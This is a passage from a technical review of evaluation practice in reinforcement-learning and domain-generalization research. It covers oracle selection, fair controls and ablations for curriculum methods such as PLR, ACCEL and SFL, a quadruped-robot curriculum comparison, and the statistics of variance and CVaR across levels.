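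Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that every method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers label oracle results and limit access to the test data. Practice still varies. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that oracle selection favours methods with more settings to tune, and *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activity from sensors, reports oracle results but calls them invalid for benchmarking. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) relies on oracle selection, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from its new environment. This describes deployment fairly, but a method that needs such data solves an easier problem, and its competitors should get the same data.

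*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) acknowledges that the alternatives to oracle selection do not work very well, but still uses ordinary validation to avoid leaking test data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the checkpoint that looks best on training data with the oracle checkpoint, which scores best on the test data. Selecting on training data recovered only about 53% of the available improvement in one test setting and 26% in another. One network was 1.03 points worse than ERM when its checkpoint was selected on training data and 2.80 points better with the oracle checkpoint. Some of this apparent room for improvement is bias from taking a maximum, since the same test data is used to pick the checkpoint and to score it.

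In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) looked for a better rule for choosing settings without test data. He designed the rule using full test results on two image datasets. It keeps the 16 of 64 settings that score best on ordinary validation, then picks the one that performs well and consistently on left-out kinds of training data. He then fixed the rule and applied it to two new datasets. It beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and lost on 9 of the 14 kinds of test data. Readers could not have told from results on the first two datasets alone whether the rule worked elsewhere.

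Procgen researchers can avoid most of this difficulty when they test on new seeds from the same generator. They can generate another 100 levels, use those to choose settings and checkpoints, and report the return on test levels they did not use for selection. The paper should then state that the method used 300 levels instead of 200, and give every competing method the same 100 extra levels. When the test changes the generator, choosing settings and checkpoints on levels from the new generator is oracle selection, while using extra levels from the old one is only ordinary validation.

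## Comparison methods and ablations

Most papers on these benchmarks introduce a method and report that it scores higher than an existing one. A comparison method is any other method that the researchers train and test on the same task. Scoring higher than a strong comparison method is a good reason to use the new method, but the two may differ in many ways, and researchers can't tell from the scores which difference mattered. A control is a comparison method that matches the new one in everything except the idea under test. An ablation is the new method with one component removed or replaced, which helps researchers find out what that component contributes.

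Suppose a paper introduces a new rule for choosing training levels and also switches to a larger network. These are invented normalized returns for all four combinations:

| | Old network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PPO with the new rule | 0.33 | 0.45 |

If the paper reports only 0.30 and 0.45, the rule seems to add 0.15. The proper control is PPO with the larger network, and the rule adds 0.03 over that.

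Ablations are harder to interpret when components make each other more effective. If the full method scored 0.60 instead of 0.45, removing the rule would lower the score by 0.18 and removing the larger network would lower it by 0.27. Those drops add up to 0.45, but the full method gains only 0.30 over plain PPO, so readers should not add up the losses from separate ablations.

### What has to be equal

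A performance difference between two methods is evidence for the new idea only if both use the same network, tuning effort, number of environment steps and computing time, or if the paper shows that these don't matter.

Changing only the network can greatly change Procgen scores. In Keshari's BigFish runs, the multi-scale network's held-out return was 3.6 times the standard network's, with the same learning algorithm, training levels and number of steps. If a paper tested a useless idea on the multi-scale network but took its PPO score from the standard one, the whole difference could be wrongly credited to the idea. In CoinRun, the multi-scale network did worse, averaging 5.10 compared with about 6.34 for the standard one. Each figure comes from three runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

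Comparing a method with a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the method's advantage. On Procgen, for example, comparing PPO with Rainbow at its default settings would have greatly exaggerated PPO's lead. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO's settings for domain randomization, reused them for every method, and then tuned the settings specific to each curriculum method. In their main environment, this last step took 60 training runs for their own method, 90 for one rival and 270 for another, so extra tuning probably doesn't explain their method's advantage.

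Environment steps and computing time can diverge, because some methods do a lot of work besides updating the agent. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, trained agents on small mazes and published the hours each method took:

| Method | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 5.8 hours | 12.4 hours |
| ACCEL | 12.9 hours | 26.6 hours |
| TRACED | 13.8 hours | not listed |

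In half a day of computing time, domain randomization can complete twice as many updates as TRACED. The fair equal-time comparison therefore uses domain randomization after 20,000 updates and TRACED after 10,000. Cho and colleagues report both results, and TRACED still solves more of the held-out mazes.

### How a curriculum method chooses levels

Curriculum methods, which the literature usually calls unsupervised environment design, have an obvious control. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), the basis of several of them, works like this:

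1. The agent plays some randomly generated levels, and the method gives each level a score.
2. The method stores the levels with the highest scores.
3. The agent trains on stored levels, more often on those with high scores and those it has not played recently.
4. The method updates the scores and goes back to generating new levels.

ACCEL extends PLR with a step that makes small random edits to stored levels. PLR reduces to domain randomization if every level gets the same score, so comparing the two shows whether scoring improves results enough to justify the added complexity.

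The score is supposed to be the regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. A method that selected levels for low returns would fill its store with impossible levels. Using regret avoids this because no agent can do better on an impossible level, so the regret there is 0.

The two usual estimates of regret rely on PPO's value network, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position. Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much results exceed the predictions, counting shortfalls as 0. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the predictions from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

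A simplified calculation shows how these estimates can go wrong. Suppose a solvable level pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the value network predicts *v* at the start. Ignoring later steps and discounting,

true regret = 1 − p

PVL = p × (1 − v)

MaxMC = 1 − v, once the agent has succeeded at least once

If the prediction is accurate, *v* equals *p*. MaxMC then equals the true regret, and PVL is p(1 − p), which is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. But an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings may be unable to tell a hard level from an easy one at the start. If the network predicts 0.8 for every level, the scores look very different:

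| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate predictions | PVL, always predicting 0.8 | MaxMC, always predicting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

When predictions are uninformative, PVL is highest for levels the agent has already mastered, and MaxMC gives the same score to every level the agent has ever solved.

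### Domain randomization in JaxNav

Rutherford and colleagues compared methods in JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots use laser distance readings to reach their goals without hitting anything. In the version with four robots, with five runs per method, the leading curriculum methods did not beat domain randomization, even though they are designed to choose better levels than chance would.

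To find the cause, Rutherford and colleagues looked at the levels the methods had stored in the single-robot version and calculated each level's learnability, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25. Their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), runs the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
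|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels played by SFL | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Selected by SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The agents trained with PLR and ACCEL had already mastered most of their stored levels, which were on average no more learnable than random ones. The success rates are weaker evidence against these methods than they appear, because they come from different agents and because random levels include impossible ones, so a method that correctly discards those will raise its average.

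Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the regret estimates track success rate instead of regret. The stored levels are better evidence for this than their direct test, which scored 2,500 levels with an even spread of success rates. In that test, MaxMC correlated only slightly with success rate, and PVL had a weak, noisy correlation with learnability. The researchers suspect that inaccurate value predictions are the cause, which fits the calculation above.

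Several ablations support the diagnosis. SFL differs from PLR in both how it collects levels and how it scores them, so either difference could explain a win for SFL. The researchers therefore swapped the scores. The older methods improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL, which is good evidence that the score itself mattered.

Another baseline was an oracle that picked only solvable levels and favoured those with the lowest success rates, which is close to selecting by true regret. It matched SFL in the single-robot version, so regret seems to be a reasonable target when a method can measure it. The oracle did poorly when it could also pick unsolvable levels.

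Another ablation gave the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This rule did worse than SFL but better than the older curriculum methods, so a large part of SFL's benefit came from leaving out levels that were already mastered or impossible.

SFL won in the four-robot version with the same number of PPO updates as the other methods, but a run on the same type of graphics card took about 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL. Part of SFL's advantage could come from the extra 38% of computing time. The extra time does not affect the finding that ACCEL and PLR failed to beat domain randomization, which needs no stored levels.

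SFL's advantage also depends on the test. In the single-robot version, all methods had similar average success rates over random solvable levels, but SFL led on each agent's worst levels, which Rutherford and colleagues measured with CVaR. In Minigrid, a standard set of small mazes, most methods again performed similarly on the usual hand-designed test levels.

### Later attempts to estimate regret

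Later researchers have mostly tried to fix the scores. Rutherford and colleagues' definition of learnability works only for levels that end in success or failure. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) extended it to other deterministic tasks by using the variance of the return, which equals p(1 − p) when the only returns are 0 and 1. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. They note that domain randomization is competitive in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones.

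In TRACED, Cho and colleagues kept PVL and added two terms. The first measures how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in a level, and the second estimates how much training on that level helps with other levels. Because TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL's procedure, ACCEL is close to an ideal control. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's mean success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. In the ablations, the first term made training levels get harder sooner, and the second brought further gains when combined with the first.

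The most direct reply to the criticism of regret estimates is *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, January 2026), which shares three authors with *No Regrets*. It proposes an estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which is large when an attempt ends worse than the value network had predicted at some point during it. If the predicted return rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the agent nears the goal, and the agent then fails, the level gets a high score. PVL would give such an attempt a score near 0. MNA gives 0 to a level that the agent has never solved, because high predictions might otherwise fill the store with impossible levels.

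Mead and colleagues tested MNA in ordinary mazes and in mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal. In most random locked-door mazes, the agent can reach the goal without the key or the door, so it seldom practises using them. Over eight runs per method in these mazes, PLR performed very badly with PVL or MaxMC as its score, but with MNA it was the best of the existing methods. SFL, which uses learnability as its score, did poorly. The versions of PLR differ only in their score, so comparing them gives convincing evidence for MNA in this setting. The results also suggest that learnability is not a better score in every environment.

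The same paper introduces DEGen, a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. DEGen with MNA did best in the locked-door mazes, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger. Mead and colleagues gave all methods the same number of updates, but training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. They argue that in large mazes the performance justifies the extra time. For a user with a fixed amount of computing time, the relevant control would be PLR with MNA and four times as many updates.

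### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Most of these comparisons use mazes or other two-dimensional tasks. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (October 2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built at their university in Wrocław. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, for a total of 350 runs.

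A level in this study is a patch of terrain. Eight numbers set the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, the height and size of blocks, and the height and spacing of smaller bumps. Another number, the difficulty *d*, shrinks all the features towards flat ground:

level at difficulty d = flat + d × (full level − flat)

A step that is 5 cm high at full difficulty is 1.25 cm high when *d* is 0.25 and 0.5 cm high when *d* is 0.1, before scaling for the robot's size. The robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends far enough from where it started. Its policy receives no terrain information, but the value network does during training, so that scores such as PVL can be used to distinguish levels.

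The curricula include three versions of domain randomization. The ordinary version draws terrain at full difficulty, the easy version uses a difficulty of 0.1, and the mixed version draws a new difficulty between 0 and 1 for each level. ACCEL gets its new levels from the same generator as the easy version and then scores, stores and edits them, so the easy version is the control for everything ACCEL does after generating a level.

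Other entries are PLR, several variants of ACCEL, a simplified SFL that uses PLR's store, and PAIRED, which trains a generator to propose levels where a second agent outperforms the first. Gilewicz and colleagues also included a terrain curriculum that is common in robotics but rare in papers on curriculum methods. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they don't travel far enough.

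All methods used the same PPO agent and nominally the same number of environment steps. On Go1, the budgets still differed:

| Method | Steps simulated | Steps the agent learned from | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, all versions | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 1,000 million | 786 million | 0.7 |
| PAIRED | 2,000 million | 1,000 million | 1.3 |

ACCEL spends about a fifth of its steps scoring levels without learning from them. Counting those steps toward the training budget is fair to a user who pays for simulation, but it means ACCEL's agent learned from fewer steps than the control's. Scores on Go1 were still rising at the end of training, so this could have lowered ACCEL's score there.

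#### How the control changes the verdict

The main test used 2,048 random levels at a difficulty of 0.25. Another test used seven kinds of terrain that no method trained on, such as regular stairs, slopes, trenches and waves. The table shows Go1's success rates, along with results at full difficulty, the difficulty used to train ordinary domain randomization.

| Method | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Held-out terrain | Random levels, full difficulty |
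|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 3.9% |
| Domain randomization, easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| Domain randomization, mixed | 61.2% | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 8.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 16.0% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 4.1% |

On the random levels, ACCEL's success rate is 18.8 points higher than that of ordinary domain randomization, but 7.9 points lower than that of domain randomization with the easy generator. ACCEL would have looked very successful if ordinary domain randomization had been the only control. The easy generator alone raised success by 26.7 points, and adding ACCEL's scoring, storing and editing reduced that gain. A success rate of 61.6% is also closer to the achievable maximum than it appears, because the test commands make the robots turn. Even if Go1 followed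 every command perfectly, it would get far enough from its starting point in only about 70% of levels.

Ordinary domain randomization, trained at difficulty 1, solves 3.9% of levels at that difficulty. The easy version, trained at 0.1, solves 13.2% of them. Its advantage in the test at difficulty 0.25 is therefore not just a result of that test being closer to its training difficulty. The agents trained at full difficulty apparently learned little from terrain on which they nearly always failed.

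Ordinary domain randomization was also a weak control because its terrain ranges were tuned on only one robot. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the ranges on W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for it, and scaled them by size for the other robots. At a difficulty of 0.25, domain randomization solved 84.5% of the levels on W01-TEK and ACCEL solved 90.5%. On Barkour, domain randomization solved 20.9% and ACCEL solved 54.7%. A fair control needs its range of levels tuned as much as the curriculum method is tuned. The choice of range may also help explain why domain randomization did well in JaxNav, where agents could already solve most random levels.

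#### How the test set changes it back

On held-out terrain, ACCEL beats the easy control on Go1 by 6.5 points, after losing to it by 7.9 on random levels. Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.001 for the win and 0.02 for the loss, so chance is not a good explanation for either. The other robots show a similar pattern, though less clearly:

| Robot | ACCEL minus ordinary version, random levels | ACCEL minus easy version, random levels | ACCEL minus easy version, held-out terrain |
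|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | +6.0 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Go1 | +18.8 | −7.9 | +6.5 |
| Go2 | +7.8 | −5.4 | +9.6 |
| Barkour | +33.8 | −4.8 | +10.0 |
| Spot | +2.5 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

The losses on Go2 and Barkour are within the variation between runs, but on random levels ACCEL clearly beats the easy control only on Spot, where no method solves more than 18% of the levels. On held-out terrain, it leads on all five robots. Curation therefore seems to help, but testing only on random levels could have missed this benefit, and using ordinary domain randomization as the only control would have exaggerated it.

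Gilewicz and colleagues also measured how large each terrain feature could get before a robot failed half the time, with all other features flat. Their figures for Go1 suggest why the two tests disagree:

| Method | Widest gap | Highest downward step |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full difficulty | 0.0 cm | 3.7 cm |
| PLR | 0.0 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Domain randomization, easy | 2.1 cm | 6.1 cm |
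| Domain randomization, mixed | 2.0 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Terrain curriculum | 2.1 cm | 7.7 cm |
| ACCEL | 0.8 cm | 7.8 cm |

ACCEL's agents handle higher steps than the easy control's but are worse at crossing gaps. Random levels at a difficulty of 0.25 combine all the features and have gaps of up to 1.5 cm, so an agent that trips over small gaps fails many of these levels. The held-out trenches are 5 to 20 cm wide, far wider than any method managed on Go1, so being good at small gaps probably doesn't help there. The held-out stairs go up to 8 cm, so ACCEL's ability to handle higher steps does help. This explanation fits the numbers, but Gilewicz and colleagues did not test it, for example by removing the gaps from the random levels.

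The mixed version of domain randomization is harder to beat on held-out terrain. ACCEL leads it by only 2.6 points on Go1, with a p-value of about 0.05, and trails it by 1 point on W01-TEK. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, ACCEL leads by 4 to 6 points. Some of the benefit on held-out terrain may therefore come from practising at a range of difficulties, which doesn't require scores or stored levels.

#### Changing one component at a time

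The fourteen curricula share many parts, so several pairs amount to ablations. PLR adds scoring and replay to domain randomization, and SFL and one variant of ACCEL each change only how an existing method scores levels.

| Change | Robot | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomization → PLR | Go1 | +11.0 | +8.1 |
| PLR's score from PVL to learnability (SFL) | Go1 | −0.8 | +2.2 |
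| PLR's score from PVL to learnability (SFL) | Barkour | −2.4 | +8.2 |
| ACCEL's score from PVL to learning progress | Go1 | +10.3 | −4.7 |

Learning progress is the change in the agent's return on a level since it last played that level. Using it as the score gives ACCEL the best result of all fourteen methods on Go1's random levels, but lowers its result on held-out terrain by almost 5 points. The result of even a clean ablation can therefore depend on the test.

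Learnability clearly beat PVL in JaxNav, but not consistently elsewhere. The inconsistency may be because the value network could see the terrain, and PVL is close to learnability, p(1 − p), when the value predictions are accurate. The study's version of SFL also only approximates the original, which periodically replaces its stored levels with a new selection from a large random sample.

Unlike PLR, ACCEL starts from easy levels and edits the levels it stores. The study has no ablation that scores and replays easy levels without editing them, so the results show the combined effect of ACCEL's scoring, storing and editing, but not how much the editing contributes.

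#### The strongest rival

For each robot, Gilewicz and colleagues ranked the methods on four sets of levels and counted how often each method had the best average or was not significantly below it. The terrain curriculum from robotics did so in 13 of 20 cases and ACCEL in 11, while PLR and ordinary domain randomization never did. This count somewhat favors methods with inconsistent results. On W01-TEK, a variant of PAIRED that averaged 70.3% counts as tied with the leader because its runs varied so much, while the easy control, which averaged 90.2% with little variation, does not.

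The terrain curriculum matters as a comparison method because it is simple, needs no estimate of regret and is already in common use. On Go1, it beats ACCEL by 8.6 points on random levels and performs about as well on held-out terrain. For someone who has to train a walking robot, the first question is whether a new curriculum beats this one. The terrain curriculum is not a control for ACCEL, however, because the two differ in almost everything. The easy and mixed versions of domain randomization are better for testing whether scoring levels helps.

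## Variation between levels

Researchers who repeated an experiment from scratch, with the same method on the same game, would get a somewhat different held-out return. The result depends on four things that they leave to chance or choose arbitrarily:

- the run, because each one starts from different random weights and collects different experience
- the training levels, because another 200 seeds might teach the agent more or less
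- the test levels, because some samples of levels are easier than others
- chance within an episode, because the same agent can solve a level once and fail on it the next time

The amount of randomness within an episode depends on the benchmark. When Keshari repeated an action from the same saved Procgen state, the result was always the same. Most of the randomness in Procgen episodes therefore probably comes from sampling the agent's actions, so a greedy agent would play a given level the same way every time. The walking robots in Gilewicz and colleagues' study also act without randomness, but each episode has a randomly drawn walking command.

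### How the variation adds up

Suppose R runs of a method all play the same L test levels, E times each. Leaving the choice of training levels aside for now, the variance of the mean return is

σ²<sub>run</sub> / R + σ²<sub>level</sub> / L + σ²<sub>both</sub> / (R × L) + σ²<sub>episode</sub> / (R × L × E)

Here σ²<sub>run</sub> measures how much runs differ in overall skill, and σ²<sub>level</sub> measures how much levels differ in difficulty. σ²<sub>both</sub> covers runs that are unusually good or bad at particular levels, and σ²<sub>episode</sub> covers differences between episodes of the same agent on the same level. The standard error is the square root of the total.

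The second term does not contain R, so adding runs does not reduce it. If the 100 test levels happen to be easy, they are easy for every run, and averaging over more runs only gives a more precise estimate of the return on those levels.

For example, if a game awards 10 points or none and the agent solves it half the time, the variance of a single episode's return is 25. Of this, 0.25 might come from differences between runs, 6.25 from differences between levels, 4 from the interaction between run and level, and 14.5 from chance within the episode.

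| Runs | Test levels | Episodes per level | Variance from runs | Variance from levels | Other variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 100 | 4 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

With 100 test levels, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.25. Going from 3 runs to 12 reduces the standard error here about as much as going from 100 levels to 1,000. On easy-mode Procgen, however, the nine extra runs would take about 27 GPU-hours per game, while the extra levels require no training. The third row has the same number of episodes as the first but a smaller standard error, because playing a new level provides more information than replaying an old one.

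Researchers usually calculate the standard error from how much the runs' average returns differ. In this example, with 12 runs on the same 100 levels, that method would give about 0.16, but the full standard error is 0.30. The smaller number is correct for estimating how well new runs would do on those 100 levels, but readers generally want to know about the game as a whole.

### Testing two methods on the same levels

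Most papers compare methods, and then the difficulty of the levels matters less, provided that both methods play the same ones. A level that is hard for both lowers both averages equally and doesn't affect the difference. If level difficulty varies equally for the two methods, and ρ is the correlation between their returns across levels, then the levels contribute

2σ²<sub>level</sub> × (1 − ρ) / L

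to the variance of the difference. With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.025 for 100 shared levels, or a standard error of 0.16. If each method had its own random sample of 100 levels, ρ would be 0 and the standard error would be 0.35.

Testing methods on the same levels still leaves the part of the difficulty that is specific to each method. If one agent is better at jumping and the other at dodging, a test set with many jumps favours the first.

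Sharing levels matters less when there are many of them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced PLR, samples its Procgen test levels from the full distribution, so nearly every episode is on a new level. Gilewicz and colleagues use 2,048 random levels. The standard deviation of success rates across levels cannot exceed 50 percentage points, so the levels add at most 50/√2048 = 1.1 points to the standard error of one method's average. With 100 levels, the maximum is 5 points.

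### What 384 episodes can show

The random floor that Keshari measured on Heist's held-out levels is an average over 384 episodes. A level pays 0 or 10, and random play solved 31.5% of them, so the mean is 3.15. The standard deviation of a single episode's return is

10 × √(0.315 × 0.685) = 4.65

and the standard error of the mean is 4.65/√384 = 0.24. Halving it would take 1,536 episodes.

This calculation treats the 384 episodes as independent, which would be correct for the whole game if each episode used a new level. But Keshari had 100 held-out levels, so many episodes repeated a level. Suppose the episodes are evenly spread over the 100 levels, and random play's expected return varies between levels with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error for the whole game is then √(4/100 + (21.6 − 4)/384) = 0.29. In the extreme case, where random play always solves some levels and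 never solves the others, the standard error would be 0.46.

The generalization gap has this problem twice, because Garcin and colleagues and most others calculate it from two samples of levels. An agent that has memorized nothing still shows a gap if its training levels happen to be easier. With 200 training levels, 100 test levels and the level variance of 6.25 from the earlier example, the standard deviation of this accidental gap is

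√(6.25/200 + 6.25/100) = 0.31

That hardly matters for Heist's gap of 3.94 after 25 million steps, but it could account for a gap of 0.3. More runs on the same two sets of levels would not help.

### Three draws of test levels on Heist

Keshari also found that whether a result was statistically significant could depend on which levels were used for testing. He kept the same 100 held-out levels, but each test ran 128 episodes on levels drawn at random from that set. Procgen does not fix the seed for these draws unless the user sets one, so retesting the same weights uses a different selection. If the draws are independent, 128 episodes cover about 72 of the 100 levels.

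Keshari compared the standard network with the multi-scale one on Heist, with six runs of each after 25 million steps. Averaged over three draws of test levels, the multi-scale network had a held-out return of 3.34 and the standard network 2.67. When Keshari tested this difference on each draw separately, the p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a paper that used only one draw could have reported a significant improvement or no clear difference, depending on the arbitrary seed used to draw the test levels.

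This could have happened even if the three draws differed little in difficulty. With 128 episodes per run, chance alone would typically change the difference between the networks by about 0.2 from one draw to the next, and the agents' sampled actions changed along with the levels. A p-value near the threshold is very sensitive to shifts of that size. The difference between the networks' generalization gaps was larger, at 1.06, and was significant on every draw (p ≤ 0.019).

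Keshari fixed the seed of each draw and averaged each run's results over all three draws. He did not treat the three results of a run as separate evidence, because they come from the same weights. Counting 12 runs tested three times as 36 runs would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √3. The three draws also came from the same pool of 100 levels, so they probably vary less than three completely new samples would.

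### Whether anyone redraws the training levels

The formula so far assumes a fixed set of training levels. If researchers divide their runs equally among K different training sets, the variance gains another term:

σ²<sub>train</sub> / K

In the usual Procgen protocol, K is 1, so adding runs does not shrink this term. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* trains on levels 0 to 199 of each game and calls this the standard protocol. *Rogue-Gym* (2019), a benchmark of generated dungeons, also used only one set of levels of each size. It trained agents on seeds 0 to 19 and then on seeds 0 to 39 to test whether more levels help. They did, but part of the improvement could have come from seeds 20 to 39 being unusually useful.

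No study seems to train one method on several different sets of 200 Procgen levels and report how much the held-out return changes, though such a study would be easy to overlook. In the closest work, *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) needed many agents with different scores because they wanted to predict from an agent's weights how well it would generalize. They trained each Minigrid agent on a single level and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They also trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and tested them on 500.

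Moulin and colleagues trained agents on single levels in Minigrid to get a wide range of scores, including agents that did not generalize at all. They expected agents trained on several levels to score closer to the average. This is plausible, since one unhelpful level matters less among many, but they did not measure the effect separately. Their agents differed in both training levels and random start, so the spread of scores combines σ²<sub>train</sub> and σ²<sub>run</sub>. The size of σ²<sub>train</sub> with 200 levels is therefore unknown.

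Researchers could measure the variation between training sets by doing three runs on each of five sets, which would take only about 45 GPU-hours per game in easy mode. The variance of the five set averages would be roughly σ²<sub>train</sub> + σ²<sub>run</sub>/3, and the differences between runs on the same set would give an estimate of σ²<sub>run</sub>.

A simpler option is to give every run its own 200 levels, which takes no extra compute. The standard error across runs would then include variation from the choice of training levels, although it could not show how much of the total variation that choice caused. Both methods in a comparison should use the same list of level sets. However, the scores would be harder to compare with published results on levels 0 to 199.

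Methods that generate levels throughout training, such as domain randomization and most curriculum methods, do not have this problem. Each run produces its own levels, so the differences between runs already include variation between levels.

### Success on the worst levels

An agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes may fail one time in ten on every level, or it may solve 90% of the levels every time and never solve the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes these cases. For success rates, CVaR at α is the agent's mean success rate on the fraction α of levels where it succeeds least often. At α = 10%, CVaR is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

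Rutherford and colleagues proposed CVaR as a test for curriculum methods, because these methods are supposed to produce agents that cope with any solvable level. They considered the usual hand-designed test levels too arbitrary to show this. Their procedure is:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Let the agent play 10 episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
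4. Let the agent play those levels again, and report its mean success in the new episodes.

They do this for each run and for a range of values of α. Each run therefore has its own set of worst levels.

Without the restriction to solvable levels, the worst levels would mostly be impossible ones, where every method scores 0. In a maze, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists. Gilewicz and colleagues had no such check for rough terrain, so they also report success on levels that at least one run of any method had solved. They used separate episodes to select the levels and to score them. For the robot Go2, this restriction excludes about half of the levels at full difficulty. However, adding a method to the study can change which levels count as solvable.

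#### The bias from ranking and scoring on the same episodes

The new episodes in step 4 are necessary because a level can look hard through bad luck. Suppose an agent solves every level exactly half the time, so its true CVaR is 0.5 at any α. It plays four episodes on each level. By chance, it fails all four on 1/16 of the levels, or 6.25%, and succeeds exactly once on 4/16, or 25%. The apparent worst quarter consists of the 6.25% with no successes and another 18.75% with one success, so its score is

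(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.19

Gilewicz and colleagues got the same 0.19 in a simulation with 2,000 levels. More episodes reduce the bias but don't remove it. With ten episodes per level, the apparent worst quarter would score 0.30, and the apparent worst 1% only 0.09.

The bias can also reverse a comparison, because it is larger for agents whose results vary from episode to episode. Suppose another agent never solves 15% of the levels and always solves the rest. Its worst quarter includes all the levels it can't solve, so its CVaR is 10/25 = 0.40. Its apparent score is also 0.40, because its results on each level never vary. The agent that solves every level half the time has a higher true CVaR, 0.50, but a lower apparent score, 0.19.

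Gilewicz and colleagues avoid the bias with cross-fitting. They run each agent on every level in two separate passes of four episodes, rank the levels on the first pass, and score the worst quarter on the second. They then swap the passes and average the two results. In their simulation, this gave 0.49. Cross-fitting uses every episode for both ranking and scoring, while the procedure of Rutherford and colleagues needs extra episodes, but only on the worst levels.

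The correction also has a large effect on real results. When Gilewicz and colleagues tested ordinary domain randomization on the robot W01-TEK, the mean success rate was 84.5% and the cross-fitted worst-quarter rate was 84.6%. The levels that looked worst in one pass were no harder than average in the other. Ranking and scoring levels on the same four episodes would have produced a worst-quarter rate of about 62% even if all levels had been equally hard.

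Scores from fresh episodes still tend to be too high when the ranking is noisy, because the selected levels leave out some of the hardest and include easier ones. For example, if an agent solves a quarter of the levels 25% of the time and the others 75% of the time, the true worst-quarter score is 0.25. With four ranking episodes per level, scoring the selected levels on those same episodes gives 0.20 on average, and scoring them on fresh episodes gives 0.37. With ten ranking episodes, the fresh score falls to 0.29. A cross-fitted CVaR is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and papers should state how many episodes they used for the ranking.

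### Comparing methods level by level

Two methods can have the same average because they do equally well on every level or because they solve different levels. To distinguish these cases, Rutherford and colleagues calculate each method's success rate on every level, averaged over runs, and plot one method's rates against the other's. In single-robot JaxNav, both methods in each pair solved many levels every time. On the remaining levels, their own method, SFL, usually had the higher success rate.

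Chance also affects these plots. Gilewicz and colleagues pool five runs of eight episodes each, so each success rate is based on 40 episodes. If two identical methods each solved every level half the time, their measured success rates would still differ by an average of 8.9 percentage points per level. Each would be ahead on about 46% of levels, and they would tie on about 9%. Reporting that a method wins on 46% of levels is therefore uninformative without the share of levels on which it loses.

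They compare the observed differences with this binomial noise. For each level, they calculate the average absolute difference they would expect if both methods had a true success rate of (A + B)/2, where A and B are the observed rates. They average this over all levels and compare it with the average observed absolute difference. If the two numbers are about equal, the test has not found any levels that suit one method better than the other.

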